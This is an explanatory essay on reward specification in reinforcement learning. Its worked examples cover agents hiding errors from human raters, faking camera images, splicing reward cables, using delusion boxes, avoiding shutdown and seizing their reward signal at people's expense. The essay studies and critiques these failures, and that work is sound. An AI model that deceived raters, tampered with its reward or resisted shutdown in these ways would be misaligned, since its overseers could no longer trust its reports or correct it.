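The test confirms what the first examples suggested about the care robot with rewards on rooms only. The table gives discounted shares of time at γ = 0.9, with the robot starting in A. Alternating is good and the other two behaviours are bad.

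| Behaviour | Share in A | Share in B | Share of steps with "go" | Value with 1 in A | Value with 1 in B | Value with 1 for "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 0.526 | 0.474 | 1 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 |
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B for good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Alternating loses under both of the table's rewards on rooms, and the test covers the infinitely many others. A mix of 9/19 of the first bad behaviour and 10/19 of the second has a share in A of 9/19 + 1/19, or 0.526, which is exactly the share for alternating. The share in B then matches too. Because alternating is an average of the two bad behaviours, no reward on rooms makes it the only optimal behaviour.

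A different discount factor would not help. The weight on staying in A is γ/(1 + γ) and the weight on moving to B is 1/(1 + γ), and both are positive for every γ between 0 and 1.

A more elaborate visiting schedule, such as three steps in each room, would not help either. The robot's share in A is at least 0.1, because it starts there, and at most 1. So every behaviour, even one that uses memory or chance, has a share between those of the two bad behaviours.

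Rewarding "go" can make alternating the only optimal behaviour. Both bad behaviours have a "go" share of 0.1 or less, so no average of them can reach alternating's share of 1. A reward of 1 for each "go" gives alternating a value of 10, compared with 0 and 1 for the bad behaviours. The designer could also keep the reward of 1 in A and add a bonus for "go", which makes alternating the only optimal behaviour if the bonus is larger than 0.474.

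The comparison also explains why the wider class works. When shares are recorded for each pair of room and action, alternating has a share of 0 for every pair with "stay". Both bad behaviours spend some of their time on such pairs, so no average of them can match alternating. Miura makes the general point that the occupancy of a policy without chance is always a corner of the set of possible occupancies, meaning that it is never an average of the occupancies of policies that behave differently. This gives a second proof that the designer can make any such policy optimal. With rewards on rooms only, the shares for "stay" and "go" are added together, which puts the point for alternating between the points for the two bad behaviours.

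The blue-block robot failed for the same reason when its designer could set only one weight. The robot saw more blue when gathering than when idling, but less than when painting.

### Dominated visit distributions

A policy's *visit distribution* is the list of its occupancies without the factor 1 − γ. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if some reward function on states and some discount factor give it a strictly higher value than every other visit distribution available from the same starting state. All others are *dominated*, which means that no reward on states can single out any of them.

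If only one behaviour is good, the test at a given discount factor is equivalent to this definition. A dominated behaviour fails the test at every discount factor, as alternating does in the two rooms.

Turner and colleagues define the term so they can exclude dominated behaviour from their theorems, which are about what is strictly optimal. But dominated behaviour may be what a designer needs.

Whether alternating is dominated depends on the environment. The example environment in their paper has another pair of states, and the agent can remain in only one of them. Alternating between these two states is *not* dominated, because it is the quickest way to return to the one the agent cannot remain in. Something similar would happen if a nurse in room B sent the care robot back to A after every visit. With a reward of 1 in B, alternating would still be worth 4.74, but the robot could no longer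 move to B and stay there, and staying in A would be worth 0. The existence claim would then be true for the same class of reward functions.

### "Most" reward functions

The same paper is better known for proving that *most* reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. This result doesn't cover every reward function, though people sometimes take it as a reason to think that none is safe.

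A third small environment shows how the theorem works. The robot starts in a hall. It can switch itself off for good, or it can go to room A, after which it can stay in A or B or move between them as it likes. Take a reward of 1 in one of the four states and 0 in the other three. There are four versions of this reward function, depending on where the 1 is:

- In the "off" state, it is optimal for the robot to switch itself off.
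- In A, it is optimal to go to work and stay in A.
- In B, it is optimal to go to work and move on to B.
- In the hall, which the robot leaves at once, all its choices are equally good.

Two versions favour going to work and one favours switching off. The theorem uses "most" in this sense. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and count all the ways of redistributing its numbers among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, and the agent can reach the states concerned only by taking these actions, then at least as many versions favour the first action as favour the second.

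The proof pairs each version of the reward function that favours switching off with one that favours going to work. In the example, being off for ever resembles staying in A for ever, so swapping the numbers for "off" and A produces the partner. Different versions have different partners, so at least as many favour going to work as favour switching off. Here, those that favour going to work are in the majority because the robot can also go to B.

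Turner and colleagues describe this as seeking power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure power by taking the best result the agent could obtain under each of many reward functions and averaging those results. If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The robot in Room A can choose the better of two rooms, so Room A has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

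A further theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over the long run. For any given state in which such an agent could remain for ever, the agent ends up elsewhere under most reward functions. Shutdown is usually such a state, with no way out, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Turner and colleagues' example, the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to let the ghosts catch the player immediately, although most of these functions look nothing like the game's own score.

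None of this affects the existence claim. If the designer of the robot in the hall wants it to switch itself off, a reward of 1 in the "off" state and 0 elsewhere makes switching off the only optimal behaviour. With 99 rooms instead of two, 99 versions of this reward would favour going to work and only one would favour switching off, but that one would work just as well and be no harder to find.

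Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights each version equally, whereas designers do not choose rewards at random and usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to specify a version that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem does not measure how hard it is to find such a version.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) says the theorems suggest that an agent would "very probably" resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. Going from "most" to "probably" is valid only if the goals that agents end up with resemble a draw from the reward functions he counts. The thesis also extends the results beyond optimal policies and shows that agents seek power in a larger proportion of cases when more power is at stake. A larger proportion still leaves room for exceptions, and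 one exception is enough for the existence claim.

The existence claim can also be false where there is no power to seek. In the two-room example, the robot can always go back, so none of its choices closes off any options. But no reward function defined on the rooms makes the robot visit both patients regularly.

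## Rewards that grade only what the agent sees

A designer who can reward actions can make almost any fixed behaviour optimal. Many reward functions, however, ignore actions and depend only on the current image from the agent's camera. In his 2019 post, Turner argued that no such reward function seems able to get us what we want from a capable agent in the real world, even if the agent never tampers with the reward process.

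He gives the designer the best possible judge of images, a moral and intelligent person who studies each image for as long as they like and rates it. The rating becomes the reward. But the judge sees only the image. If it is completely black, they do not know what is happening in the dark. If it shows people dying, they cannot tell whether the people are real or somebody has edited the picture perfectly. Rating whole histories of the world would be much easier, since the judge could give 1 to every history that leads to something better than the present and 0 to the rest.

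The argument has four premises:

- The reward at each step depends only on the current observation.
- Some good situations and some bad ones produce the same observation.
- The agent can bring about a highly rewarded observation by bad means and keep it in view.
- The agent is farsighted enough that the cost of arranging this hardly matters.

Turner also assumes that the agent can work out the optimal policy. He wrote that a good reward function "could be" impossible to supply, but he gave no proof.

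### A robot that packs parcels

A robot packs parcels at a table. Its camera points at the table and can show only two images, a packed parcel or an open box. A conveyor belt soon carries each finished parcel away, so a robot that keeps packing sees a packed parcel with probability 0.6 at every step and an open box otherwise. A robot that idles always sees an open box. The robot can also spend 50 steps mounting a photograph of a packed parcel in front of its lens, while the camera still shows an open box.

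Suppose a packed parcel earns 1 and an open box earns 0. The discounted average of the reward is 0.6 for honest work, 0 for idling and γ⁵⁰ for the photograph. The photograph scores higher than honest work if γ⁵⁰ exceeds 0.6, which happens when γ is above about 0.990.

Choosing different reward values would not help the designer, as with the single weight on blue. For honest work to be the only optimal behaviour, a packed parcel must earn more than an open box. The best behaviour is then the one with the largest discounted share of packed parcels, so the threshold stays at 0.990 whatever the exact values are, even if they are the ideal judge's ratings. Rewards of 1 and 0 are good below the threshold, but above it the existence claim is false for rewards on these images.

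The threshold depends on how often honest work produces the best image.

| Share of honest steps that show a packed parcel | The photograph is better if γ is above | Steps after which a reward counts half at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.990 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 329 |
| 0.99 | 0.9998 | 3,448 |
| 1 | never | – |

In the last row, honest work earns the highest possible reward at every step. The photograph cannot improve on that, and the robot loses 50 rewards while mounting it, so a good reward function exists at every discount factor. But the share has to be exactly 1, because one open box in every hundred steps is enough to make a very farsighted robot prefer the photograph.

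The threshold also depends on how long the set-up takes. If mounting the photograph took 5,000 steps instead of 50, the threshold in the first row would rise from 0.990 to about 0.9999.

### Ambiguous images and control over them

Turner's post relies heavily on the fact that one image can correspond to several situations, but this alone does not rule out a good reward function. A photograph of a parcel and a real parcel look the same to the robot's camera, but if the robot has no photograph and cannot make one, honest work is optimal. Turner accepts this, writing that looking at blue objects may be the only way to earn a reward for blue images, and that one has to examine the environment to find out.

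These rewards can also fail when the agent's observations are unambiguous. Even when the care robot knew exactly which room it was in, its designer could not make it visit both patients by assigning rewards to rooms.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the agent can produce the rewarded image by bad means and keep it in view. Suppose that at every step the staff have the same chance of finding the photograph and taking it down, after which the robot has to start again. If a photograph lasts 75 steps on average, it is in place for 75 of every 125 steps in the long run, or 60 per cent, which is no better than honest work. If the staff remove it sooner than that on average, honest work is optimal at every discount factor, assuming the robot cannot keep the staff away.

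### The claim about AIXI

Turner's most extreme application of the argument is to AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. It discards programs that its observations contradict and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. This makes it a convenient model of an agent that overlooks nothing.

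A weighted sum of colour values is highest when every value with a positive weight is at its maximum and every value with a negative weight is zero. If blue has a positive weight and red and green have negative ones, the best image is solid blue. Ordinary scenes rarely look like this, so useful work scores below the maximum, while a screen in front of the lens can get the full score. Weighted sums are particularly vulnerable to this, since a less restricted function of the image could give the top rating to every image that honest work produces.

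This explains why AIXI would prefer a blue screen to useful work, but Turner claims that AIXI would cause a disaster. If nothing could ever disturb the screen, sitting still would be optimal, and so would any amount of harm that didn't affect the screen.

If somebody might remove the screen, AIXI can gain reward by preventing it. With γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-million chance at each step of permanently losing the screen reduces the value by only about 0.01 per cent, but an optimal policy would still take any precaution that saves more reward than it loses. The best precaution could be a locked door or something catastrophic, depending on what AIXI can do. Turner's claim therefore needs a further assumption about AIXI's powers that he does not state.

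### Giving the reward function more information

Turner lists several conditions under which the problem might be smaller or absent. The parcel robot can be used to check them.

Turner expects richer observations to help. Suppose the robot has to fetch the photograph and its mounting from a stockroom, and its camera shows the stockroom throughout the 50 steps. When it works honestly, the robot also spends 2 per cent of its steps there, fetching tape. The rest are divided as before, so it sees a packed parcel at 58.8 per cent of all steps.

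The designer can now penalise the image of the stockroom. With γ = 0.999, the set-up takes up about 4.9 per cent of discounted time. If the reward is −20 for an image of the stockroom and 1 for an image of a packed parcel, the discounted average rewards are 0.188 for honest work, −0.025 for the photograph and 0 for idling, so honest work is optimal.

The test for narrower classes gives the exact limit of this method. Suppose the robot can put a picture of anything in front of its lens. If every image has at least as large a share of discounted time in honest work as in the set-up, a mixture of such fakes can reproduce the shares of honest work, so no reward on images makes honest work better than every fake. Otherwise, some image has a larger share in the set-up, and a penalty on that image alone makes every fake worse than honest work. In the example, this method stops working once γ is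 above about 0.9996. If honest work never involved the stockroom, it would work at every discount factor.

**A longer memory.** Turner thinks his argument also covers rewards that depend on the last n observations, unless n is ridiculously large. But in the original example with two images, a memory of ten images already helps a great deal. If successive images are independent, an honest robot sees ten open boxes in a row about once in 10,000 steps, but this happens at 41 of the 50 steps of the set-up. With a large enough penalty on ten open boxes in a row, honest work is better than the photograph unless γ exceeds about 0.999997.

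A more patient robot could avoid this penalty by preparing the fake in short intervals between parcels and using a film of normal packing instead of a photograph. Then no run of ten images would need to look suspicious.

Turner says the problem doesn't arise if the agent can observe everything, at least in a finite, deterministic environment, because a theorem guarantees that some Markov reward has a desirable policy as its only optimal policy. This is right if the reward can depend on the action. If the reward can depend only on the current observation, the care robot is a counterexample, even when it sees a different image in each room.

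Turner exempts methods in which people grade sequences of observations. This exemption is too broad for rewards that do not also depend on actions. Suppose the robot can fill its boxes with bricks instead of goods, and the images look the same either way. Then, as with the scratches on the care robot's walls, every honest policy has a bad counterpart with the same value, however complicated the reward on sequences of images.

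Here the robot gets as much reward for bricks as for goods from the first step, so it needs neither a photograph nor farsightedness. The designer could install a scale or penalise the robot for picking up a brick.

Histories contain more information than single images. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that a reward based only on the current observation is the same for two histories that end in the same observation, even if those histories make different states likely. They propose a reward that depends on the *belief*, the probability of each state given all observations and actions so far.

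An agent has to calculate these probabilities from a model of its environment, and errors in the model can build up from step to step. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a limit on the resulting error in the reward, provided the influence of earlier states fades quickly enough. Even with exact probabilities, the agent cannot distinguish situations that follow the same observations and actions.

### Human raters with a partial view

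Human raters are often in much the same position as Turner's ideal judge. The user of a chatbot may see its answer but not the web pages it consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when such raters provide the reward.

Lang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers widely use to train chatbots. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better. One algorithm learns a reward from many comparisons, and a second trains the agent to maximise it. In earlier theory, the rater was assumed to see everything. In their model, the agent still sees the full state, but the rater sees only observations.

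The rater cares about what really happened and has to infer it. After a sequence of observations x, the rater considers various courses of events possible, each with some probability. Let V(x) be the average true total reward of these courses of events, weighted by the rater's probabilities. The rater then prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(x) − V(y))))

where β measures how consistently the rater chooses the option that seems better. With β = 1 and a difference of 1 between V(x) and V(y), the rater prefers x about 73 per cent of the time.

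With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm can infer the differences in V from these probabilities. But standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats V as the value of what actually happened. If each state always produces the same observation, the optimal policy under the learned reward is the one that looks best to the rater on average. Its *apparent value* is the average of V, and its *true value* is the average of the true total reward.

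Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the policy by more on average, and its apparent value is higher.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the policy by less on average, and its true value is lower.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification can be harmful even though it gives the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

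Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly optimal with one that has the highest apparent value. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the equation

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly optimal policy. The difference, apparent value minus true value, is therefore larger, so there must be more overestimation or less underestimation.

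The theorem classifies failures and doesn't show that RLHF always fails. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the policy that looks best is truly optimal, even though the rater overestimates it.

### An installation log

In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so if the CUDA installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

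Suppose the installation of CUDA succeeds half the time. The true total reward is 1 for installing the drivers alone and 11 for installing CUDA too. It is −4 if the CUDA installation fails and the error is visible, and −5 if it fails and the assistant hides the error. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater may suspect a hidden failure. If the rater gives this a probability of 0.5, the rater expects the reward to be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

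| What the assistant does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent value, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When the rater's suspicion is 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates that policy's value by 1.5. If the suspicion exceeds 5/6, hiding errors no longer looks best to the rater, and RLHF gets the right result.

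More suspicion does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best choice is to stop, which has a true value of 1. But at a suspicion of 0.9, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, while trying and logging any errors appears to be worth −2.5, which is also its true value. This leads to overjustification, where RLHF selects the attempt, although it will probably fail, because it shows that the assistant is not hiding anything.

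When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is truly best, but standard RLHF never selects it. An attempt with hidden errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, which looks better. Attempting therefore always has a higher apparent value than stopping, whatever the rater suspects.

There is still a good reward function on logs for this case. Giving 1 to a log that mentions only the drivers, and 0 to every other log, makes stopping the only optimal policy. But it also scores a successful installation below no installation, and a rater who wants CUDA would be very unlikely to give such ratings. Turner makes a similar point about reward functions on images, which may have to assign whatever numbers lead to the right behaviour instead of grading what the agent sees.

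A second example from Lang and colleagues has no good reward function. The agent chooses once between a, b and c, and c is truly best. The outcomes of b and c look the same to the rater, but choosing c occasionally leads to the outcome of a instead. If the observation shared by b and c gets a higher reward than the observation of a, then b is optimal, because it always produces that shared observation. If the shared observation gets a lower reward, a is optimal. If the two rewards are equal, all three choices tie.

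The observations that follow c are a weighted average of those that follow a and b, so no reward on observations can make c the only optimal choice, however the rater makes the comparisons. This is the condition that the test for narrower classes checks. It proves that the existence claim can be false for rewards on observations, even without a farsighted agent or a fake display.

### Taking the rater's beliefs into account

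Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it is based on the false assumption that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues tested a version that is given the rater's exact beliefs, using the task with CUDA and a similar one with NumPy, a library for numerical computing. In the second task, NumPy normally installs without a message in the log, but the assistant can request a long log that the rater dislikes reading.

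| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief when the log has no message about the installation | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Installs and logs errors | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Silent success: 0.9 | Stops | Installs with the normal log (best) |
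| NumPy | 0.5 | Silent success: 0.1 | Installs with the long log | Installs with the normal log (best) |

Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four settings, while the version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Each result was the same in all ten training runs. But the raters were simulated and followed the model exactly, and the tasks had only a handful of states. The experiments mostly confirm the mathematics and give little evidence about how often such failures occur in large systems.

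The failure in the first row occurs because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the rater considers them equally likely, an algorithm could add 100 to the value of one and subtract 100 from the other without contradicting any of the rater's choices. It might then assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors.

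Even unlimited feedback can't distinguish two sets of true totals if their average difference, under the rater's beliefs, is the same after every sequence of observations. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback determines the true totals, up to a constant, exactly when any two reward functions on states whose totals are indistinguishable in this way have totals that differ only by a constant. The NumPy task satisfies this condition because the rater confuses only stopping with a silent success, and all the other sequences, which the rater sees clearly, provide enough information to tell the two apart. The CUDA task doesn't satisfy it, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in the second row to luck.

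If the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned totals. If it does not hold, accounting for the rater's beliefs can lead to a worse policy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which a reward function fits all the feedback, but its optimal policy is worse than the one standard RLHF would select.

They also consider a rater who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. For this rater, apparent and true value are always equal. For example, a rater who knows that the assistant always installs CUDA with errors hidden will treat a missing message as a failure. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real raters do not know the policy.

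People also don't assign probabilities to entire sequences of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated hand that was in front of the ball but not holding it. An algorithm given the raters' beliefs could have attributed their approval to grasping.

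Lang and Forré show that feedback determines the true totals if the rater's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Since nobody has a complete list of the features people use, they suggest building the belief model from a large pretrained AI model, but they have not tested this.

A rater can also see everything that happens and still misjudge the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which a user is satisfied with a conversation but later does badly because of a decision that the conversation led to.

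Another approach is to show more of the agent's behaviour to whoever assigns the reward. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second model reads the agent's whole trajectory and reports any deception, and the agent loses reward if a verifier confirms the report. In tests with small language models, this limited deception more than earlier methods did. The theoretical guarantee requires a penalty large enough to cancel what the agent gains by deceiving, and a verifier accurate enough that truthful reports score higher than false ones.

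## Rewards sent through a channel the agent can control

So far, the agent has always received exactly the number that the reward function assigns. In a real system, this number has to travel to the agent, perhaps through a keyboard, a cable and a computer's memory. The designer's *rule* determines which number to send, and the *signal* is the number that arrives. An agent that maximises the signal may do best by taking control of the process that delivers it, which researchers call *wireheading*, instead of doing what the designer meant to encourage.

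*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) cites animal research in which rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains became addicted to it and forgot to eat and sleep.

### The rule and the signal

Suppose a clerk scores the parcel robot's work from 0 to 1 at every step, and a cable carries the score to the robot. The robot can spend 50 steps splicing the cable and then send itself a 1 at every step forever, in place of the clerk's scores. The lowest score the clerk can give during those 50 steps is 0, so splicing earns a discounted average reward of at least γ⁵⁰ under any scoring rule, or about 0.951 when γ = 0.999. Splicing the cable is therefore the optimal policy under every scoring rule for which no other policy earns that much.

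A rule that gives 1 for every correct action avoids this problem, because splicing then only wastes 50 steps. As with the photograph, though, a very farsighted robot will still prefer splicing if a score is occasionally lost. If the cable can carry a 10 but the clerk can type at most a 1, splicing beats even perfect honest work once γ exceeds about 0.955. No rule available to the clerk changes this, so the existence claim is false in this case, however much the clerk sees.

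With the photograph in front of the robot's lens, the reward function still applied, but to a misleading image, so better information could help. A better sensor does not help against a spliced cable, because the splice changes the signal after the reward function has produced it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call interference like the photograph tampering with the *input* of the reward function. They call interference like the splice tampering with the reward function itself, which includes changing its code or its output.

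Turner's argument about camera images sets wireheading aside, so it would still apply if the cable were secure. A camera that sees everything would not prevent wireheading.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examine which idealised agents, all similar to AIXI, would deceive themselves if they could. A *delusion box* sits between each agent and the world and can replace any observation with another before the agent receives it. At every step the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged.

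| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 and can leave the other information as it is |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a series that is easy to predict |
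| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use the box consistently, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world |

The agents do not know at the start that the box exists. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to its existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

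P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.6, a probability of about 0.71 is enough.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, because not all of them are rigorous theorems. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designer intended, but it only seeks knowledge, so it is of little use to a designer who wants parcels packed.

They also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. In a special case, the only alternative to the original code is a feeble program that always gives itself a reward of 0. The reinforcement-learning agent receives the full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. The delusion box is therefore more worrying than a harmless addiction, because the agent still has a reason to act in the world. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky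 had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI.

### Treating the signal as evidence

An agent might avoid these problems if it tried to maximise the *true* reward, meaning the number the designer intends, and used the signal only as evidence about it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study whether such an agent can learn what the designer wants. In their model, every state has a true reward, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption function.

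They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent collects over t steps than the best policy for someone who knows the environment. The worst-case regret is the largest regret over all environments the agent might be in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, with rewards evenly spaced between 0 and 1, then for every policy π

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × (the largest worst-case regret of any policy)

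Learning can therefore do no better than halve the worst possible result.

Suppose a robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes at each of 100 steps. Its reward signal is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The signal may be correct, or a short circuit may have reversed it, so that the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot observes the same numbers in both cases, so it has to behave the same way. If it spends x steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − x in the first case and x in the second, so one of the two is at least 50, compared with 100 for the worst policy.

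The general proof also uses pairs of this kind. It pairs each environment with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent sees the same signal. An agent's true rewards over t steps in the two environments add up to t, so getting more in one means getting equally less in the other.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes all connection between the signal and the true reward. They then make the problem easier by assuming that only a limited number of states have a false signal, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even under these assumptions, they construct environments where an agent that maximises the signal and one that maximises expected true reward both do almost as badly as possible.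 Both agents' long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states whose signal might be false. With ten such states, it is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower produces a false signal, the agent gets no evidence from other states that the signal is wrong.

*Decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in one state can receive a rating of another, makes learning possible again. For example, a person in the laboratory might rate the shower while the robot is not in it. If at most q states distort the ratings received there, the agent can find the true reward of a state by getting ratings of it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since most of those ratings must be right. If one state may be faulty, ratings from three are enough.

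Under these conditions, an agent that can always get from any state to any other can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time. The average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward then falls towards zero. This result requires the errors to depend on where the agent is when it receives a rating. A person who overrates the shower in every rating would mislead the agent everywhere. The same would happen if the agent controlled all the sources.

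Decoupled feedback adds sources of information to the environment and requires the agent to aim at the true reward instead of the signal. It doesn't change the class of reward functions. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses at random among states with high observed reward, which can help if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. This also changes the agent, which no longer follows an optimal policy.

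### The message and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable agent would discover on its own that wireheading is advantageous. The agent in the paper has to learn how its environment works, including what produces its reward.

Cohen describes their main example in Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The designer has a perfect measure of what they want: a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for exactly how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

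Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera reads.

As long as the camera works and has a clear view, both hypotheses predict the same reward, however much data the agent collects. To tell which is right, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The agent receives a 1, as the second hypothesis predicts. An accident, such as dirt that makes a 3 look like an 8, would also support the second hypothesis, because the reward always follows what the camera sees. If the agent concludes that the designer wanted the reward to be sent, rather than the world to be good, "no observation can refute that", according to Cohen and colleagues.

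The argument rests on six assumptions, which concern sufficiently advanced agents and mostly claim that something is likely:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis the designer intended.
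4. A test that separates the two hypotheses costs little under either of them.
5. With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first assumption means the agent will think of the second hypothesis. The next three give it a reason to test that hypothesis, and the last two let it exploit the result.

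The conclusion is that the agent takes control of its reward and then protects that control. In an article in The Decoder, the researchers explain why this would endanger people. The agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans", so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The researchers write in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

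### Which assumptions matter most

The third and fourth assumptions determine whether the agent runs the test. Suppose that honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, the test takes ten steps without reward, and seizing the signal takes another 50. With γ = 0.999, the agent loses about 0.006 by testing if the first hypothesis is true and gains about 0.34 if the second is true. So the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability above about 1.7 per cent.

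An agent biased so strongly towards the first hypothesis that it gives the second a probability of one in a million would not make this test. But ordinary rewards cannot create that bias, because they fit both hypotheses equally well, so the designer has to create it some other way. A single accident with the camera might also remove the bias. Penalizing tests, for instance by switching off any agent that covers the lens, only works if the agent cannot find a test that carries a smaller penalty or is harder to detect.

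The argument also requires an unknown environment. Cohen notes in the interview that a chess program can receive the rules as code, so it does not have to learn what its actions do. Nobody has such code for the real world. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the fifth assumption fails for a program that can only move chess pieces, but access to the internet would give an agent many more possibilities.

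The step from seizing the signal to fighting people for energy is harder to defend. Suppose the agent already controls its signal, has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of losing it for good, and has γ = 0.9999. Removing this risk would add only about one part in 100,000 to its value. An attack on humanity that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile only if the agent's chance of losing its signal in the attack were below about one in 100,000. The sixth assumption, that the agent would *probably* win, is not enough to justify attacking in this case, though it would be if people were about to cut the cable, since the agent would then have little to lose.

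Whether systems trained with rewards try to obtain rewards at all is a further question, about training and not about optimal policies.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people, and agents that avoid risk, and raise concerns about each. All three change the agent and leave the class of reward functions unchanged.

### Making the rule matter again

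A more direct approach is to have the agent predict what each course of action would lead to and score the predictions with its current reward function, instead of maximising a signal. The agent then gains nothing by splicing the cable, because its current reward function assigns no value to large numbers arriving later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation* and trace it to a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

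In one example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the reward function changes to the correct one. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An agent that maximises the reward signal makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

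With current-reward-function optimisation, an agent that takes later changes to its reward function into account has a reason to keep its present one, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its present function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to prevent or cause changes, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

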